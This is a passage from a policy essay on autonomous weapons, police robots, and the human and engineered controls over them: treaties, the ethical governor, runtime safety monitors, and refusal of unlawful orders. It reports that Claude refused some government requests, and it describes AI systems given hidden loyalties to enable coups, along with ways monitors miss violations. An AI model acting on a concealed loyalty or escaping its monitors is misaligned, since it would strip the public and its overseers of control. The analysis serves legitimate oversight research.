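Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Fewer would probably sign a treaty, because accepting one is harder than voting for a resolution. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

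### The arguments for and against binding rules

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. He accepted that humans should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a more careful version of that claim, that robots might follow the laws of war better than soldiers.

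The US delegate said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when armies should review a modified weapon. The delegate suggested a mandate of several years with specialist subgroups, but did not reject an instrument outright. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that countries face different threats.

Supporters of a treaty answered that delaying was also a decision. Austria's delegate said that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law differently. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, adds that armies are reportedly already testing and deploying the weapons. Rules would be harder to agree on once armies used the weapons routinely.

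Russia is right that autonomous weapons don't operate outside the law. An army may not launch an indiscriminate attack with any weapon. But existing law doesn't specify how well a commander must be able to predict a weapon's behaviour before switching it on, and if every state chose its own answer, a rule about human control would restrain nobody. The American request for time is more reasonable on technical questions such as modifications, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to commit to a binding result, since states could have worked on those questions while negotiating a treaty.

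Supporters could give up on consensus and negotiate elsewhere, perhaps through the General Assembly. Governments negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW in 1997, after the CCW's own rules fell short of one. That treaty changed the behaviour of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours began leaving in 2025. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, where the major military powers take part. A strict treaty without those powers might still discourage manufacturers, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

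### What the experts agreed about human control

The experts' own report isn't binding, but they adopted it by consensus on 4 September, which makes it the best guide to what all these governments can accept. According to the chair, it requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and explains how people exercise both. It also contains measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime and to preserve responsibility.

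The July draft required "human judgement and control". The new version changes the word order so that "human" no longer comes before "control", which might suggest that something other than a human could exercise control. A United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate said that humans may exercise it directly or indirectly.

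Indirect control could mean very little. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye put on record its view that the text creates no new legal standard, does not require constant direct human control, and allows a weapon to act autonomously within limits a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, an officer could approve a target profile on Monday, and a weapon could use it on Thursday to attack someone the officer had never seen. The officer would have had general authority over the weapon, but no information about that person and no chance to spare them.

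The ICRC had urged states to keep the July draft's four measures for putting human control into practice, along with its requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Panama later complained that the adopted report lacked some of the guidance on applying control in practice. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had important paragraphs removed through last-minute demands. The July draft contained no ban on weapons that target people, and the ICRC was still asking for one after the November conference.

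### The gap for policing

Even a perfect protocol would not cover most of the machines that could use force on civilians, because the CCW applies only to armed conflict. This includes civil wars for states that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but the amendment excludes riots, isolated acts of violence and other disturbances that fall short of war. A government could therefore keep a promise never to use autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers and still let its police use them on a crowd.

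Banning a weapon in war doesn't automatically keep it away from the police. International law bans tear gas as a method of warfare but permits police to use it, and police in many countries carry expanding bullets that soldiers may not fire in war. Tear gas is banned in battle because it might provoke retaliation with something deadlier, while police use expanding bullets because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander.

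Police use of force falls under human rights law, which protects everyone's right to life. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons in war or peace unless their use conforms with the right to life. But no treaty specifically prohibits police from buying such weapons, though a court could rule against a police force after one had killed someone.

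Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016, argued in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016) that the case against fully autonomous weapons was even stronger for police than for armies. Soldiers can often attack people for belonging to the enemy's forces, but police must judge what a particular person is doing, whether that person threatens anyone, and whether something short of force would work. They also have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect. A machine might recognise an enemy uniform fairly reliably, but it would have no similar marker to distinguish a man about to shoot his family from one who is threatening to shoot himself.

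Heyns also argued that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. This claim is harder to assess, since an officer who fires in panic hardly shows the victim respect either. The argument about individual judgement doesn't depend on the dignity claim. Heyns saw a use for machines that remain under meaningful human control, because they can give the operator more choices, but he wanted that control to come with a higher standard of responsibility.

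In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic extended the argument to other rights. People might stay away from a lawful protest if autonomous weapons were watching it. Developing and using the weapons might require mass surveillance. Victims might have no effective remedy, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that a commander or programmer intended an unlawful killing. Robodebt supports this last concern, because responsibility for it was spread across many people.

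A rule for police could start from the ICRC's proposed ban, but it would have to apply in peacetime and cover electric shocks, chemical sprays and physical restraint, because negotiations about lethal weapons concentrate on killing. A workable rule might forbid any machine to use force on a person unless a named officer has decided to use that force on that person at that moment. The officer would have to consider alternatives and give a warning where possible, as the principles of necessity and proportionality already require. The department would have to keep a recording of the incident and let an independent body examine it. The rule should also bind prison staff, immigration agents and private guards, or whoever it left out would end up using the machines.

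The ICRC's proposed ban on *developing* anti-personnel weapons would also help, because police usually buy equipment that someone else has designed, and fewer companies would design these weapons if armies couldn't buy them.

### The American directive

The US defence department has had its own policy, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva text does, as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

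The word "appropriate" is flexible. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators, the directive requires people to be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. That resembles Türkiye's reading of the Geneva text and helps explain why the United States could accept "control and human judgment".

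The directive requires weapons to undergo realistic testing and stay within the time and area their operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Several senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles can skip this review, but the exception covers only systems that target objects, so a weapon that selects people must go through it.

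The directive does not forbid such a weapon, however. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the policy without asking Congress. The directive also doesn't bind police forces or immigration agents. It gives better guidance on building a predictable weapon than the published accounts of the Geneva text do, but it protects the people such a weapon targets much less than the ICRC's proposal would.

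### Do supervisors correct the machine?

Both texts assume that human judgement makes a difference. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested one part of that assumption in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then receive a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI and change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

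People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, which is called automation bias. Among the most knowledgeable, the bias levelled off. Participants' answers also depended on their trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be. The result suggests that a short training course might make supervisors worse, by giving them confidence without enough knowledge to notice mistakes. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study can't show how trained officers would behave.

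In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember the mark and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, which they didn't know. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

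Other experiments have found less deference to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They gave people a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The last group were civil servants, who had recently seen a national scandal over an algorithm that wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud. So automation bias isn't inevitable, and people may be more careful after a public failure.

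Agreeing with a machine can be reasonable, because the machine may be right. In the table's invented example, a supervisor first judges whether each target is an enemy or a civilian, and she is right 70% of the time. She then sees the machine's answer, and its mistakes are independent of hers. The figures show how often the final decision is right.

| What she does when the machine disagrees | Machine is right 50% of the time | Machine is right 90% of the time |
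|---|---|---|
| Keeps her answer | 70% | 70% |
| Switches two times in three | 57% | 83% |
| Always switches | 50% | 90% |

If a supervisor switches to the machine's answer two times in three regardless of who is right, she does slightly better than a bad machine and worse than a good one. To improve on the good machine, she has to know when to distrust it. For example, if she accepted 90% of its correct advice, she would also have to reject at least 39% of the wrong advice it gave when her first answer was right. To find out whether she does this, her employer would have to slip known mistakes into her work and see how many she caught, because counting her approvals wouldn't show it.

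In combat, crews have made fatal mistakes both by trusting their instruments and by acting against them. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In July 1988 the crew of the *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's system correctly recorded that it was climbing. A rule telling operators to trust their instruments would have helped the *Vincennes* crew but not the Patriot crew.

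Human control can still be useful despite these cases, because a supervisor can also refuse an unlawful order or recognise that someone is surrendering, and accuracy figures don't measure either ability. But a supervisor who has one minute and no independent information mostly serves as someone to blame. Asking for her judgement before showing her the machine's might help, although participants in Holbrook's experiment answered first and still changed their minds. Another source of information, such as a second camera or someone on the ground, seems more promising.

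### Anthropic and the US defence department

In February 2026 the US government and Anthropic, an American company that makes the Claude AI models, began a dispute about human control. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the defence department the previous July. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the company wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

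The company said that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Officials replied that commanders had to know a tool would work when they needed it for a lawful task. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that favours the department, notes that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material about violence.

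When the talks failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label previously applied mostly to foreign adversaries. The department made the designation official in early March. Contractors had to certify that they didn't use Claude in their military work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed.

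- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems, and she found no basis for believing that Anthropic would. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the label unlawful retaliation.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled for the department on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law covers anyone able to disrupt or manipulate a system, whatever their motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

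The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had read the second law too broadly. She denied that it covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", in a passage quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. After the September ruling, the department could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies could still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The California judgment remained in force, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with it because the two laws involve different legal questions.

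### Should a supplier set the limits?

Neither court decided whether fully autonomous weapons are acceptable, or whether a company should be able to rule them out. The main reason it shouldn't is that voters can't remove a company's managers, which was also true of Skydio. A practical reason is that an army may discover a new restriction in the middle of an operation if the supplier can alter a model after selling it. Zittrain's example of the satellite boxes shows that this worry is realistic.

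Anthropic's two limits deserve different treatment. The limit on weapons is largely a claim about what the product can safely do. Manufacturers routinely make such claims, and an army would be foolish to ignore an aircraft maker's maximum load. The company has better access to the model than its customers do, but its judgment shouldn't be final, because independent tests could show that it was wrong. If a future model passed such tests, this reason for the limit would no longer apply.

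Better performance wouldn't remove the objection to mass surveillance. As the discussion of Bostrom's tags explained, a model that analysed everyone's movements flawlessly would be more dangerous in the hands of a bad government. Whether to allow such surveillance is a political choice that Congress should make. But permitting "all lawful uses" doesn't fully answer the objection when the law lags behind the technology. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers that they might have needed a warrant to demand from a phone company, and AI could make such data far more revealing.

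A supplier's limits are therefore easiest to defend as a temporary measure, stated in the contract before the customer signs so that the government can choose another supplier. They are also weak protection, because the defence department responded to Anthropic's limits by removing Claude and can still buy from a company that asks for no such assurances. For autonomous weapons, the department's own directive permits what Anthropic refused, and the governments in Geneva have given themselves until 2028 to decide whether any binding rule should forbid it.

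## Limits built into the machine

Treaties, department policies and suppliers' contracts are meant to control what people do with a machine. Engineers can also limit the machine itself, so that it won't carry out certain actions even when its operator wants it to. The best-known limit of this kind for weapons is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built in the late 2000s with US Army funding. It checks each proposed action against fixed constraints and blocks any that violate them. Arkin borrowed the word "governor" from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine's speed within safe bounds.

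### Why a robot might keep the rules better than a soldier

The argument for the governor starts with how soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

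A robot feels no anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it's unclear what its sensors have detected. Arkin adds that robots needn't be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks scenario fulfilment partly explains why the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

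The survey shows that soldiers' conduct could improve a great deal, but it can't show that a robot would do better. Emotions also prevent killing. Arkin himself cites Second World War interviews with 400 men, of whom only 15% had fired at the enemy during an engagement, though 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned that figure, but if even some soldiers were reluctant to kill, a robot built without fear and anger would lack that reluctance too.

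### How the governor decides

The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action. The governor allows any action that is non-lethal or is a permitted use of lethal force. Otherwise, the governor makes the robot do nothing.

The governor uses two kinds of rule to decide whether a lethal action is permitted. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the orders for the mission, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. Obligations come only from the mission's orders, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys within a certain area. The robot may use lethal force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain that requiring an explicit obligation, rather than mere permission, makes it easier to trace who is responsible for an attack.

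In simplified form, the check looks like this:

```
check(action, scene):
    if action uses no lethal force: return action
    if no named person has authorised the mission: return NOTHING
    if certainty about the target < threshold: return NOTHING
    if any prohibition applies: return NOTHING
    if no obligation applies: return NOTHING
    for each weapon, most effective first:
        option = the way of using it that breaks no prohibition
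                 and does the least damage
        if option exists and its damage <= limit for this target:
            return option
    return NOTHING
```

When the result is NOTHING, the robot holds fire and reports to its operator which rule firing would have broken. If the only problem was uncertainty about the target, the robot can move to get a better view.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone programmed to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a point where the drone could drop a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

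The governor searches for the least damaging option by starting with the most effective weapon. It moves to a weaker one only if every way of using the first would break a prohibition or do too much damage. Police have to work in the opposite order, since under the UN principles, officers should try non-violent means first. A governor for police would therefore need to start with talking and waiting, and stop at the first option likely to work.

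The design avoids the mistakes of Sheckley's watchbirds in two ways. The governor can only block or soften an attack that other software has proposed, and it can't revise its rules in flight, because Arkin's team allowed changes to the constraints only between missions and required the operator to see them. The disadvantage is that the governor operates with no uncertainty about its rules, so, unlike the uncertain robot in the off-switch game, it has no incentive to defer to a person.

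### Who authorised the mission

A second component, the responsibility advisor, makes the operator accept the rules before the robot sets out.

1. The operator confirms that they have had training in the prohibitions and know of any changes since.
2. The screen shows every obligation that could lead to lethal force, with an explanation. The operator accepts them one at a time by ticking a box.
3. The operator reads how ethicists judged similar missions in the past.
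4. The operator gives final authorisation.

Only a human can override a prohibition during the mission, and that person must first accept responsibility for doing so. Arkin and colleagues also think a robot should refuse an unethical order.

The advisor is partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. It is a good reply when the crime results from a bad rule, because somebody wrote the rule, somebody coded it and somebody ticked the box. A record of who did each of these things would have made it easier to work out who was responsible for Robodebt. But an operator who has ticked the same boxes many times may stop reading them.

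The governor gives less protection against its owner. Two people must give special permission to change the permanent prohibitions, but commanders write the obligations for each mission. A police chief could add an obligation to clear a public square, and only the prohibitions would then protect the protesters. Requiring two people helps only if they are independent, as with the separate bodies in Bostrom's scheme, so one of them should be from outside the department, perhaps a judge.

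### The airsoft players

Good rules and an honest operator can't correct what the cameras get wrong. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes an imaginary group of people playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports them for trespassing, and a police officer sends in a drone to look around. The drone detects a woman shooting a man with a rifle and fires a Taser at her. The man is another player, and she is no danger to anyone.

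Colledanchise uses the case to show how innocent behaviour can lead a robot to do harm, but doesn't apply a governor to it. The table shows a governor applied to the case, with invented rules for a police drone. The Taser counts as force that needs the governor's approval.

| Check | What the software concludes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| A named person authorised the mission | Yes, the officer | Yes |
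| The target is certain enough | 98% sure that she fired a rifle | She fired a replica |
| Prohibition: no force against someone who threatens nobody | Doesn't apply, since she is shooting a man | Applies |
| Prohibition: no force for trespassing alone | Doesn't apply, for the same reason | Applies |
| Obligation: stop anyone who is trying to kill | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Least harm: choose the mildest option that would stop her | Taser, with no bystanders in range | No force needed |

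The proposed attack passes every check, and the drone shocks an innocent woman. Two of the rules exist to protect people like her, but the governor evaluates them using the same false premise that led the drone to propose the attack. Adding more rules wouldn't help if they all depended on that premise. The responsibility record wouldn't help much either, because the officer approved a sensible rule against murder and nobody decided to shock this woman.

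Colledanchise points out that such scenes deceive people too, citing a disabled man in Sweden whom three police officers shot dead because he was carrying a toy gun. Arkin's team openly assumed that robots would one day tell targets apart accurately. Without that assumption, the governor can only ensure that a machine acts correctly given how it has identified a target, even if that identification is wrong.

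A higher certainty threshold might not have saved the woman either, because an airsoft game looks like a gunfight and the software calculated a high certainty from the scene's appearance.

A rule requiring the drone to collect new information would help more. If the drone had to give a spoken warning first, she would probably have put down the replica and explained. An officer who had to approve the shock might have remembered that the call was about trespassing, or noticed that the man wasn't bleeding. Either step would delay the drone by seconds, which could be fatal if the shooting were real.

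### Can necessity and proportionality become code?

Even if the cameras were perfect, critics of the governor would still object that necessity and proportionality are judgements, which programmers can't reduce to rules. Arkin acknowledges the difficulty in his chapter of *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in 2017 by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA). He writes that ethical rules are usually abstract and their conditions imprecise, so the same words can mean different things in different situations. Even when a rule clearly applies, the action it calls for may be vague. Rules also conflict, often with nothing to determine which takes precedence.

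In the prototype's convoy test, a person rates the military importance of the target from 1 to 5, and a table converts the rating into a limit on damage to civilians and their property. At level 1 the robot may attack only if it expects no such damage. Level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage. Arkin's team stressed that these values were hypothetical.

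So whoever picks the rating and fills in the table, not the governor, judges proportionality, perhaps days earlier and without knowing about the taxi. Picking a rating is also hard. Arkin's team gave the targets a 2 and called their importance relatively low, but called it moderate when explaining the attack on the convoy. One step on the scale can change the permitted damage from low to medium, so that difference might decide whether the people in the taxi live.

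Arkin replies that a governor needs to encode only the laws of war, which states have already agreed on, not all of ethics. Armies already turn those laws into rules of engagement for soldiers. A robot can also hold fire when the rules don't settle a case. And he is comparing the robot with soldiers, who don't judge proportionality well either. Still, he lists translating the laws into code among the "daunting problems remaining".

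This is a fairly good reply for attacks on tanks and radars far from civilians, where the only harm from a cautious rule is that an army misses some targets. It is weaker for police, because holding back can also be dangerous, as when a man is killing his family. Necessity is even harder to code, since no sensor can measure what would happen if an officer waited. A department could write cautious approximations, such as requiring a warning and forbidding force while nobody is in immediate danger. These would probably prevent a lot of unnecessary force, but someone would still have to handle the cases where they fail.

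### What engineers have built since

No army is publicly known to have put Arkin's governor on a real weapon. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the US defence department would use it, Arkin said he didn't know. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he said. In 2017 he thought ethical software might be usable in battle in a decade or two.

Arkin told Robohub that he had always meant the design to work outside war. His laboratory later developed a governor for a small humanoid robot that assists people with early Parkinson's disease. The governor intervenes when the relationship between a patient and a caregiver starts to go wrong, using rules from occupational therapy manuals.

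The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) published a survey of projects that build limits into machines. The US Naval Postgraduate School tested software that keeps undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas while they search. British researchers worked on mathematical proofs that an unmanned aircraft would choose the most ethical plan available, for example when fuel runs low or another aircraft strays into its path. In Bristol, two small humanoid robots ran a program that predicts the consequences of each proposed action and can suggest a better one. The first two projects rely largely on things a machine can measure, such as position and fuel, which are much easier to check than whether someone intends to kill.

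In *Enforcement Agents*, Tamang and Bora (2025) added supervising agents to a simulated group of drones. These agents helped the group defend an area, but it still failed in most runs.

### Checks while the robot is moving

A governor that approves an action before it starts may miss what happens next, such as a person walking in front of the robot a second after it begins to move.

One solution is a shield, a program that watches the machine's outputs and immediately overwrites wrong ones. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines an output as wrong if it breaks the safety rule, or if events outside the machine's control could then force the machine to break it. Suppose a patrol robot is moving at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop (2² ÷ 2). If someone could step out from a corner 1.5 metres ahead, the robot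 is already going too fast, even if the corridor is empty. A shield would slow it to about 1.7 metres per second (√(2 × 1 × 1.5)), or less to allow for reaction time.

Shields work well for preventing collisions because engineers can calculate stopping distances. They can't calculate a similar limit for a rule against hurting innocent people, because no formula gives the last moment at which a drone can still detect that a rifle is a toy.

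In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of checks that a robot's planning software can't bypass. When the robot requests an action, such as grasping an object, a separate layer checks whether the action is allowed in the robot's current surroundings. The layer can allow the action, refuse it, refer it to a person or change it, for example by lowering the speed. It also keeps a log and monitors the robot as it moves. If needed, it can pause or stop the robot, return it to a safe position or hand control to a person.

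The researchers tested the layer in 1,000 simulated trials per task, using a robot arm on a mobile base. In half of the trials, the robot attempted something unauthorised. In the other half, a problem such as excessive force or a person coming too close arose after the robot had started. They compared their layer with several alternatives, including imitations of two earlier systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check a robot's plans before it acts.

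| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Later violations detected | Unsafe actions that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| AutoRT and RoboGuard imitations | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Qin and colleagues' layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

The comparison convincingly supports watching a robot after it starts, since checks made beforehand detected none of the later problems. But the 61.3% detection rate is little evidence of how well a real robot would notice them. In the simulation, the researchers set the layer's probability of detecting each violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the surroundings. These values average 0.6, so a result near 60% was almost guaranteed. When Qin and colleagues varied the probability from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0% to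 96.4%. They kept it lower in some surroundings to avoid false alarms, but they didn't report how many false alarms a higher setting would cause.

The layer detected people who came too close only 24.8% of the time, because it responded to people only when the surroundings were set to "human-shared", one of four settings chosen at random. In that setting, it must have detected nearly all of them. This design would be dangerous in a security robot, because a guard who left the robot on the setting for an empty warehouse would have switched off the check that protects an intruder or a cleaner working late.

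If the layer crashes, the robot stops by default. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can cause failures when time is short. Stopping could also hurt someone if the robot froze while holding a person down, so a robot that restrains people would need to let go as well as stop.

### Limits that don't depend on the main software

A safety monitor that shares a computer with the robot's planner may fail when the planner does. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), from Mälardalen University in Sweden, therefore puts the safety monitor for a group of drones on separate hardware. According to its mathematical model, the drones could meet a target of one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours, but only if the monitor's coverage, roughly the share of faults it catches, exceeds 99.91%. The model concerns faults in the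 aircraft. The drone in the airsoft example had no such fault, so a monitor like this would have let it fire.

The simplest protection is a machine that is physically unable to do much harm. Designers can fit a weak motor, a clutch that slips when an arm meets resistance, gears that limit the machine's speed, or a frame that can't carry a heavy load. Someone who takes over the machine remotely can change its software but can't make its motor stronger.

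Speed matters most, because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. A 60-kilogram patrol robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, has 67.5 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 60 × 1.5²). At 0.25 metres per second it has 1.9 joules, about a thirty-sixth as much. International safety rules set 0.25 metres per second as the speed limit for an industrial robot arm while a worker guides it by hand from close up.

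That limit appears in ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which was revised in 2025. One part is for companies that make robots and the other is for those that install them. Where people and robots share a space, the installer can make the robot stop when someone enters, keep it at a safe distance, or limit the force of any contact. The revision includes earlier guidance that sets separate limits for different parts of the body, based on when contact begins to hurt. For a person trapped against something, the limit is about 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face.

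ISO 13482 covers robots that help people in daily life, including machines that fetch things, carry a person or support someone's limbs. Because these robots often have to touch people, manufacturers must identify how contact, a fall or a wrong movement could injure someone and reduce that risk, rather than simply keep the robots away from people.

Some of these limits are physical, but many depend on sensors and control circuits. The standards require such safety functions to be especially reliable, and ISO 10218 now also covers cybersecurity. A speed cap that anyone can change in a settings menu offers much less protection than a motor that can't exceed that speed.

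### Why the safety standards fit enforcement badly

Neither standard was written for robots that police people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 excludes law enforcement and military uses. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 excludes military robots, robots used for "public force", flying robots, and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. ISO 13482 would exclude the school drones in Florida even if they weren't considered enforcement agents, because they fly and can reach 60 mph.

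The exclusions make sense because both standards treat harmful contact, such as a factory robot hitting a worker, as a fault that engineers should make less likely or less painful. But a robot designed to knock down a gunman has to hurt him enough to stop him. Pepper gel works by causing pain, so a rule based on the pain threshold would forbid it. Holding a struggling adult would probably also take more force than the limit for the chest allows.

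Limits on a robot's speed and strength would also not cover some weapons. A Taser delivers its shock through thin wires and needs hardly any mechanical force, so a slow, weak robot could carry one. The physical limits on a Taser would have to be electrical, such as a separate timer that ends each shock after five seconds and prevents another until an officer resets it by hand.

Police departments could still apply the standards to everything a robot does except the deliberate use of force. A patrol robot that only films does not need to exceed the contact limits set for factory robots, and such limits might have protected the toddler whose foot a patrol robot ran over in California. Inspectors could check these limits with a stopwatch and a force gauge, without understanding the robot's software.

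Payload is harder to limit. The explosive that killed Micah Johnson in Dallas weighed about a pound, and a bomb-disposal robot has to lift much heavier objects. The drone that took the knife in Sacramento could lift a strong magnet, so it could probably have lifted a can of pepper spray. A weight limit can keep weapons off a robot only if the robot's ordinary loads weigh less than a weapon, which might be true of a small camera robot.

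## AI agents designed to refuse unlawful orders

Limits on a robot's speed or strength work the same way whoever gives the orders, and whether the order is to arrest a burglar or a journalist. Police officers and soldiers can tell these orders apart, and some refuse to arrest the journalist. If governments replace them with machines, that protection disappears unless someone builds it into the software. Several legal scholars have proposed building it into AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision.

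### Why rulers need people to cooperate

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the newly elected president of Russia, held out in the Russian parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters planned to storm it on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB special forces unit that was supposed to lead the assault, refused to take part, and several army commanders also held back. The coup collapsed the next day.

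Two years earlier, in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against demonstrators in Beijing, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His refusal did not prevent a massacre. His troops entered the city under other commanders, and on the night of 3 June the army killed hundreds of civilians and possibly thousands.

The Chinese government had time to replace one general, but the Soviet plotters couldn't replace an assault unit overnight. The number of people an unlawful operation needs therefore matters. Suppose each participant independently has a 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops the operation. With 50 participants, it goes ahead about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If machines do most of the work and only five people have to cooperate, it goes ahead 59% of the time. Real people influence each other, and commanders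 can often work around one refusal, but needing fewer people still makes abuse easier.

According to a summary of *AI-Enabled Coups*, even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in the report that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary, because an AI workforce might do the same work while being loyal only to the person at the top. Someone could also give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Forethought, which published the report, considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt such a coup.

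The argument is about systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and cyber attacks. A ruler would still need to control the streets, which today's police robots can't do. But the calculation above suggests that the danger begins well before machines replace everyone.

### Henchmen and law-following agents

The most detailed proposal for preserving refusal is in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. It compares two kinds of agent, both loyal to their principal. The first, an "AI henchman", avoids crimes that would probably get its principal into trouble but commits others when they benefit the principal. The second, a "law-following AI", refuses to break the law for its principal, even if nobody would find out.

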